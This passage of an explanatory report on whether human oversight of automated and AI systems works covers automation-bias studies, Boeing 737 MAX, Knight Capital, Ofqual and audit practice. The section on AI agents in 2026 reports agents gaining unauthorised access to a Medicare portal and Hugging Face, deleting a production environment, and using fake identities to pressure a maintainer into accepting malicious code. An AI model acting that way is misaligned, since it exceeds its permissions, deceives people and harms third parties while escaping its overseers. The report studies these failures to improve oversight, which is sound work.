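Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap between the columns may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, so the table doesn't show how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have alone. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI system.

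In a newer mammography study, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The radiologists also looked less often and for less time at the cancers in those images. Some of them may therefore have missed cancers because they never examined the evidence properly, rather than because they saw a cancer and deferred to the AI.

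*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Two recent trials found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were about two and a half times as high with it, and only 0.2 percent of readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output. But that is a share of all readings, including the many in which the AI was right. It would mean the pathologists adopted a tenth of the AI's errors if the AI was wrong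 in 2 percent of readings, and half if it was wrong in 0.4 percent.

The other trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, examined the notes doctors wrote in real consultations. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which is good evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale. The comparison did not measure how many of its mistakes they caught.

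### People and AI together

Whether human involvement seems to help depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, which are a reviewer's usual work.

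People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A person who is better at the task is more likely to know which outputs to reject. As AI systems improve, more reviewers will be checking a system that outperforms them.

Later medical trials with language models show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. In a second trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a review by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures,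 though the size of the gain varied and publication bias may have inflated it.

A hospital that asks whether AI helps its doctors should compare doctors who use it with doctors working alone. But an organisation that presents a reviewer as a safeguard has to show that the reviewer and the AI together do less harm than the AI alone. Many of the favourable results do not show whether this is true.

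### Why reviewers miss errors

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying problem in industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operators, then asks the operators to check that the machine is doing it well. The operators also keep the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate. They get less practice than before, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens and the work demands more skill.

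**Rare errors.** Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, measured a related effect by asking people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Signal detection theory would predict part of this increase.

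The error rates in the medical experiments, 12 in 40 for the mammograms and three in six for the trial in Pakistan, were far higher than a good system's would be. If the software is wrong only once in 200 cases, reviewers may miss a larger share of its errors than these experiments suggest. But frequent errors might have made the participants either more suspicious or more confused, so the difference is hard to predict.

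**Workload.** In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engines. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants noticed only about a third of its failures. They did much better when its reliability varied. They also did well when monitoring was their only task. The hiring manager has vacancies to fill while she checks scores, so she is closer to the participants who had several tasks.

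Whether reviewers notice errors depends on how hard each check is, as well as on the number of checks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify independently. In hiring, comparing a transcript with a video is tedious but possible, while checking whether a score of 38 fairly reflects an applicant's potential may be almost impossible.

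A language model can express a mistake in the same assured prose as a correct answer, which makes the mistake harder to notice than a garbled transcript. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this increases automation bias, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested the idea directly. The closest measurement is in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025), which found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

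**Explanations and sources.** Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each source the assistant cited supported its answer. When the assistant was right and the physician was wrong, the physician adopted its answer in 77 percent of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, compared with 34 percent if none did. When the assistant was wrong and the physician was right, the physician kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support the assistant, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

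Trusting an answer with a supporting source was reasonable, because the assistant was right on 93 percent of such questions and on only 66 percent of the others. But it also left the physicians vulnerable when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so a persuasive wrong answer may have led them both to judge the source favourably and to change their minds.

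A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, tested explanations more directly. Systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with visual explanations of how the AI had reached its conclusion, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations could have revealed that the AI was relying on the wrong features, but most clinicians did not benefit from that information.

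Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they stop practising has some recent support from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

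A fall of six percentage points is serious, but the study was observational. The doctors may have used AI for different kinds of patients once it was available, or worked under more pressure, and three months is a short time to lose an established skill. The result still matters to anyone who relies on a reviewer, because a doctor whose detection rate falls without AI still has to notice what the AI misses.

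### Michigan's fraud findings and coding agents

Laboratory participants know they are being studied, so Michigan's unemployment agency provides a comparison from ordinary administration. From October 2013, its MiDAS computer system searched benefit claims for discrepancies and issued findings of fraud, often without human involvement. A claimant could owe a penalty of four times the disputed benefits.

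The agency later reviewed the findings it had made up to August 2015 and released the totals in 2017. It concluded that about 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, compared with about 44 percent of the roughly 22,600 findings in which staff had some involvement. Either staff made false accusations much less likely, or they handled cases in which false accusations were less likely to begin with. Even with staff involved, the agency wrongly accused about 10,000 people.

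These figures do not give a detection rate, because they cover only the accusations the agency went on to make. Suppose the software flagged the same kinds of case for both groups and staff dropped only wrong accusations. Out of every 100 flagged cases, 85 would be wrong and 15 right. To bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44 percent, staff would have to drop about 73 of the 85, a detection rate of 86 percent. Even reviewers that good would leave about 12 wrong accusations for every 15 right ones, because the software produced so many errors. But the two groups of cases probably differed, and the totals don't show how carefully the staff checked.

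A more recent example comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before taking a step that could do damage. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of these requests. The company presented the figure as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

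The figure fits that explanation but does not prove it. Most requests may be harmless, in which case a careful user would approve nearly all of them. If 2 percent of requests are dangerous, the 7 percent that users refuse could include every dangerous one or none. A seeded error test, which mixes harmless imitations of dangerous requests in with real requests, would measure how often users catch the dangerous ones.

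*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, but it protects them only from mistakes they can notice before the damage is done.

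### What improves detection

Asking reviewers to form their own view first is an easy remedy that Sterz and colleagues also suggest. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that made people think before they accepted AI advice, including one in which they had to decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. People least liked the designs that reduced it most, which may be a problem for an employer who wants staff to use the software willingly.

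The medical evidence is less clear. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues recorded their own answers first, but still gave up about a third of their right answers when the assistant contradicted them. An independent first answer makes a disagreement visible, but the reviewer still has to decide which answer is right.

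Requiring people to justify their decisions can also help, depending on what they have to justify. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, told some participants in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors when the automation failed. An employer that holds its manager accountable only for how fast she fills vacancies cannot expect the same benefit.

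Warnings about particular outputs have produced one of the clearer recent gains. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three language models from different families.

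The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score measures the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so the gain doesn't show that they caught more errors. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The method also depends on the other models not making the same mistake. If they did, a green light would give the physician another reason to accept the mistake.

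The effect of training is harder to assess. The physicians in Pakistan did markedly worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of instruction, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Training that includes actual failures may work better than a general warning. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some engineering students to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid while they learned to use it. These students later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than students who had only been warned that it could fail, although their checking was still incomplete. The "forced error" mode in the Spanish guideline would give reviewers this kind of practice.

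Employers can also direct reviewers' attention to the cases where it is most useful. The strongest example is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which included about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system estimated each woman's risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the highest-risk ones. The radiologists in this group could see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

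The radiologists who worked with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and recalled only slightly more healthy women. They also did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial tested the radiologists and AI together, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. A radiologist still looked at every image, including those the AI rated low-risk. An employer that copied the method but had its manager read only the files the software was unsure about would lose that protection. It would miss any good applicant whose speech the software had transcribed incorrectly with high confidence.

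## Whether people can stop or reverse the system

A hiring manager who notices a wrong score still has to stop the rejection before the software sends it, and she may lack the authority, the time or a working button. Pilots, traders and statisticians have run into similar obstacles, in some cases after they knew something was wrong.

### From alert to effect

An intervention prevents harm only if six conditions hold:

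- somebody or something tells the person about the problem;
- she understands what is wrong and which action would help;
- she has the authority to take that action, or can reach someone who has;
- she has enough time before the harm occurs;
- the control she uses works;
- the system ends up in a safe state.

Suppose each of the six conditions holds 95 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones have held. The intervention then succeeds about 74 percent of the time. A perfectly reliable stop button would raise this only to about 77 percent, because the other five conditions can still fail.

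The condition about time is that people can respond before the harm occurs. The draft European standard covers this in its clause on the reaction timeframe. Suppose the hiring software scores a batch of applicants at noon and sends the rejections at six. A warning about bad audio reaches the manager's inbox at two, and she opens it at four. She spends 15 minutes comparing transcripts with videos, and getting permission from the head of HR to hold the batch takes another hour. She can then hold it at a quarter past five, 45 minutes before the rejections go out. If the head of HR is in a meeting until half past six, the rejections go out even though the manager did everything right.

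Training the manager to check twice as fast would save less than eight minutes. Letting her hold the batch on her own authority would save an hour, and an alert that she sees at once would save two hours. An employer that looks only at how long she spends on each file would miss the longest delays.

In other settings the harm occurs too quickly for even a vigilant person to stop it. A trading program can send thousands of orders while somebody reads one email. In these settings the organisation needs an automatic limit, or it has to make the system wait before acting.

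### Waiting for approval or proceeding by default

A designer can make a system hold each action until a reviewer approves it, or carry out each action unless the reviewer stops it. The choice matters most when the reviewer does nothing, because the first design then blocks the action and the second lets it proceed.

| What the reviewer does with a wrong output | If the action waits for approval | If the action proceeds unless stopped |
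|---|---|---|
| Notices the error | No harm | No harm, if she acts in time |
| Is absent or busy | Delay | Harm |
| Thinks the output is right | Harm | Harm |

Holding the action is therefore fail-safe only against absence, and only if the delay itself is harmless.

Suppose the managers at the earlier hypothetical employer are away for a tenth of the files. The software makes 500 errors in 10,000 applications, and the managers catch 60 percent of the errors they review. If the software proceeds by default when they are away, 50 errors go through unreviewed and the managers miss 180 of the other 450, for a total of 230. If the software waits, the managers eventually review all 500 errors and still approve 200 of them. Waiting therefore prevents 30 wrong outcomes and delays 1,000 files.

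Waiting for approval also creates work, because somebody has to deal with every action, including the great majority that are correct. An organisation under pressure can reduce that work by approving faster, as users of coding agents may be doing when they accept 93 percent of permission requests. It can also set a deadline after which the software proceeds by default. If a rejection goes out automatically when the manager has not responded within 48 hours, the screen still has an "approve" button, but a wrong rejection can once again go out while she is on holiday.

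A more defensible way to save labour is to sort actions by how easily someone could undo them. The hiring software could move files between folders without asking, since someone can fix a mistake there in a few clicks, but hold every rejection for a person to review. This only works if somebody has correctly judged which actions are reversible.

### When stopping does harm

The AI Act's stop function has to bring a system to a halt in a safe state, but some systems have no such state, and in others, whether a halt is safe depends on what happens to people during it. For example, an insurer that uses software to screen requests for treatment could hold every refusal until a physician confirms it. This is safe for the patient if she gets the treatment in the meantime, but if she has to go without it, waiting for the physician has the same effect as a refusal. An organisation therefore has to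 consider what happens to the affected person during a halt before it chooses a default.

Stopping a system does not undo its earlier effects. An employer can withdraw a mistaken rejection while the vacancy is open, but once someone else has signed the contract, it can do little more than apologise. In a police example from the EDPS, officers detain and search people whom a system has flagged, then release them after a human assessment. The assessment corrects the record but does not undo the detention and search.

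Restoring a computer system from a backup may undo the damage but not the interruption. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was given a routine bug to fix and deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live system that customers depend on. The service was out for 13 hours. An approval step before the deletion would have taken a few minutes.

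### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had MCAS, which was conventional software, not AI. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Pilots could also disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches.

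In principle, the pilots had a working control and full authority to use it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counteract it immediately and follow a procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with official guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Based on them, it classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

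The classification determined how strict the equipment's safety requirements would be. Boeing counted on a prompt human response, which reduced the protection its engineers had to build and left less protection if that response did not come.

Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several procedures came first, while the test pilots had only one problem to recognise.

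The NTSB compared three flights, because another crew had flown the Indonesian aircraft with the same fault just before the accident:

- The crew on the earlier flight countered several movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the system back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They flew on with manual trim and landed.
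- The crew on the accident flight in Indonesia faced more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes. They countered nearly all of them, but not fully the last few.
- The crew in Ethiopia discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. The aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The data also suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before the crash, after which MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

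The earlier crew's success shows that a pilot could recognise the fault and stop it, but not that a designer could count on every crew to do so. On the Ethiopian flight, disconnecting the motor prevented further movements but did not reverse the earlier ones, so the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it and the aircraft was not in a safe state.

The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots, and recommended that manufacturers assess their assumptions about pilots' responses against all the alerts a failure could produce. An employer could apply the same principle to its hiring software. Testing the manager with one clear warning would reveal little about how she would respond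 when the same fault had also filled her inbox with complaints.

### Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had about 45 minutes to act, compared with the pilots' several minutes, and they also had a warning beforehand. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

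Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July it installed new code on the program's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold the requested number of shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that tracked those shares, and nobody had tested the function since.

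When the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders activated the old function. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted stock and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions (sales of shares it did not own). It ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

The first warnings had arrived at 8:01. Over the next hour and a half, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the program and described an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in, so nobody learned of the fault from them, although they arrived in time for Knight to fix it.

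After the opening, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen relied entirely on people watching it. It raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. The account had a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average pace, positions would have passed the limit in less than a second, so even a perfectly attentive person could not have enforced it. An automatic block could have, but Knight had not connected the limit to one. Knight knew how to automate such a control, since one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

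Knight also had no procedure for halting the program, and no guidance on when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function there as well and increased the losses.

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the whole event, though the case is sometimes used to argue for automatic limits and against human checks. Knight had installed the code in stages from 27 July, so a second technician would have had days to compare the eight servers. People might also have acted on the emails before the market opened. Once trading had started, the firm was relying on people to intervene, and they were too slow.

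Knight still held the shares after the program stopped. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges, in a case the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Ofqual's grading algorithm

Time was less of a problem in England in 2020, when the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades using a statistical formula based partly on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds were disproportionately affected.

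Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for statisticians in Britain, offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the offer. People with the relevant expertise were available, and because the grading process took months, they would have had time to review it.

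The detection rate counts only corrected errors, so an adviser with no power to correct them scores zero, however many she identifies, unless she persuades someone else to act. A regulator can reasonably have advisers without giving each of them a veto, since it might then never publish any grades. But they should not be counted as a safeguard against errors they can only describe.

The government and Ofqual did have the power to reverse the system, and they used it after a public outcry. Four days after students received their A-level results, they abandoned the calculated grades and went back to the teachers' assessments. The grades themselves were easy to change, but universities had already confirmed places based on the calculated grades, and some popular courses were full.

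Formal power to override a system is not necessarily enough to stop it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued. Finding out whether staff can use their authority in practice therefore requires checking what happened to colleagues who used it.

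### Reported approvals in Gaza

An approver may have the power to refuse but too little time to find a reason to use it. The most serious allegation of this kind concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, on a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

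Some sources said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources also said that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

If this account is accurate, the process waited for approval, so a strike could not have gone ahead without an officer. But checking that a target is male reveals an error only when the system has marked a woman or has matched the wrong voice or phone to the name. A male civilian would pass the check every time. Doubling the time to 40 seconds would not help him unless the officer used it to look at the evidence that he was a militant.

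The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement published by *The Guardian*. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and military rules.

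The two accounts partly concern different things, since a directive can require an independent examination even if officers in the field spend only 20 seconds on it. The 20-second figure is a recollection by a few anonymous officers, not a measurement, and may not apply to other units or later periods. Logs of what analysts opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute, but outsiders do not have them.

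A military strike is also the clearest case of an effect that nobody can reverse. A mistakenly approved strike may kill everyone who could complain about it, whereas a job applicant can still complain after someone mistakenly approves a hiring decision.

### AI agents in 2026

The systems in the earlier cases each did one kind of task, so their owners could at least have known where to look for problems. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps that it chooses itself. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested whether people would notice when agents went beyond what anyone had asked.

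**The Medicare portal.** OpenAI was running an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, that was researching medical spending. The agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

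| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 in the morning | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
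| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

(Some reports give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

The consequences seem to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information accessed consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Ministers called the impact relatively minor. The harm was small because of what the portal contained. Human oversight did not limit it, because nobody who could have intervened knew about the access while it was happening.

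Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach, as well as OpenAI's delay in reporting it. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A person reading one run per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to read a billion. At that scale, people can review only the runs that software selects for them, so they can catch a breach only if the software selects the run in which it happened.

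The 54 days are an upper limit on how long OpenAI took to find the incident, because its staff may have noticed it before documenting it. OpenAI was reportedly slow to notice another incident too. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat.

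OpenAI took another four weeks after the discovery to tell the agency, and its email then sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox for tips from the public. A stop button would have made no difference at any point. The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected platform, which would make unauthorised access harder whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

*Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a routine evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure what they could do. Someone was well placed to intervene at the time, but that person did not work for AISI.

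AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone may use and propose changes to. The agent created fake online identities and used them "to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code", according to AISI, as quoted in Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026). A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

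Human review worked here as its supporters hope, partly because proposed changes stayed out of the project by default until a maintainer approved them. The code would have stayed out even if no maintainer had responded. The agent could get it in only if a maintainer wrongly approved it, so it focused its efforts on getting that approval. One rejection does not show how often maintainers would withstand such pressure, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers with little time.

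AISI's own staff took longer. The most serious case unfolded over 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The institute's monitoring was not built to watch the evaluation as it ran, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, and the security team noticed a problem on 28 July through unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems. The team then contained the incident within about an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute declared an incident and ended its tests. The staff had the authority and a working control, and stopping the tests was harmless, but they had no person or system to alert them a day earlier.

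AISI said that the most serious attempts were unsuccessful, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. Those actions included messages and files that an agent sent directly to real people, with no maintainer in between, so each recipient had to recognise the danger alone. AISI now wants evaluators to justify internet access case by case and to use monitoring that blocks out-of-scope actions during a test. Both measures reduce the need for a person to notice the danger in time.

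The maintainer also had no reason to trust the code, because it came from strangers, and many reviewers of agents will lack that advantage. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in security and related fields and found that people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand it decisions they never meant to give away. A programmer who has accepted a company agent's changes every day for a year may read the next one with much less suspicion.

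## Records and tests that show whether oversight worked

A programmer who approves a coding agent's changes without reading them leaves the same record as one who reads every line: an approval, a name and a time. Similarly, a hiring manager's clicks on "confirm" don't show whether she checked the AI's candidate scores. To learn whether she catches wrong scores, her employer needs evidence that would look different if she missed them.

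### Three claims about a review

When an employer says a human reviews every score, it could mean that its policy requires a manager to check the scores, that its workflow allows her to check them, or that her checks catch errors. Each claim can be true while the next is false, because a policy can require checks that nobody has time for, and a manager with enough time can still accept a garbled transcript as accurate.

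A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly separates a stated control, the mechanism that carries it out and the evidence that it operated. It connects them with a distinction that auditors have long drawn between a control's design, its implementation and its operating effectiveness. In the hiring case, the claims and the auditor's questions line up roughly like this:

| Claim | Auditor's question | Where to look |
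|---|---|---|
| The policy requires review | Design: would the check catch errors if a competent manager did it as written? | The policy and the instructions for low scores |
| The workflow makes review possible | Implementation: does the check exist in daily work? | The manager's permissions, workload and access to the videos |
| Review worked | Operating effectiveness: did the check catch errors over the period? | Tests and re-checks that compare her decisions with the right answers |

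A written policy can still fail the design test, for example if it requires managers to check each score against the software's own transcript.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining aspects such as the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An employer can document a reviewing manager's authority with system permissions and her capacity with a staffing plan, but can show her diligence only through how she handles the files.

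Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. They argue that a recorded review in such cases may provide little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a problem. Their perspective paper presents no new data, so it doesn't show how common such arrangements are.

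### Why a signature is weak evidence

Company auditors had to check whether human review worked long before the question arose for AI. Under US law, auditors of larger listed companies must assess the companies' internal controls over financial reporting. In many of these controls, a manager reviews figures that somebody else produced. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), guidance from the staff of the US audit regulator, warns that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that such a review is effective. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an organisation for the audit profession, repeated the warning and added that auditors cannot rely only on asking management.

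The PCAOB staff illustrate better evidence with a company that has four branches. Each month, a branch's financial controller compares its expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor selects some of these reviews, obtains the figures the controller used and repeats the analysis. She compares her results with the controller's and checks what the company did about the differences. She also considers whether the threshold is low enough to reveal an important error.

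Auditors call this reperformance. In hiring, an auditor would pick a sample of files, watch the videos and note which scores she would change. She would look at the manager's decisions only afterward, because seeing them first might influence her own.

The PCAOB staff also warn auditors not to infer that a control works because nobody has found any errors. An employer that has received no complaints therefore can't conclude that its manager catches wrong scores, especially since rejected applicants rarely learn how the software transcribed their answers. But errors that did get through count as evidence against the control. If a review relies on a computer-generated report, the auditor has to test the report too, and the hiring manager's review relies on the transcript in the same way.

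Professional auditors have often fallen short of these standards. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by the regulator's 2010 inspections, the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion on the company's internal controls. Inspectors frequently cited insufficient testing of management reviews.

A hiring check should allow less room for small errors than a financial audit does. The auditor checks whether errors could make the financial statements materially wrong, so a review that misses minor discrepancies can pass. But a wrongly rejected applicant loses her interview even if her case barely affects the employer's annual error rate.

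### What the AI Act will put on file

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers and deployers will have to create or keep several records that bear on oversight:

- Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider must write technical documentation before it sells the system. The documentation must assess the oversight measures needed under Article 14, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the output.
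- Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system in use and keep the logs it controls, with the same six-month minimum.

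The technical documentation can show that the provider considered, when designing the system, how a manager would recognise a bad transcript. But the provider writes it before the employer's manager has reviewed any applicants, so it cannot show whether oversight worked.

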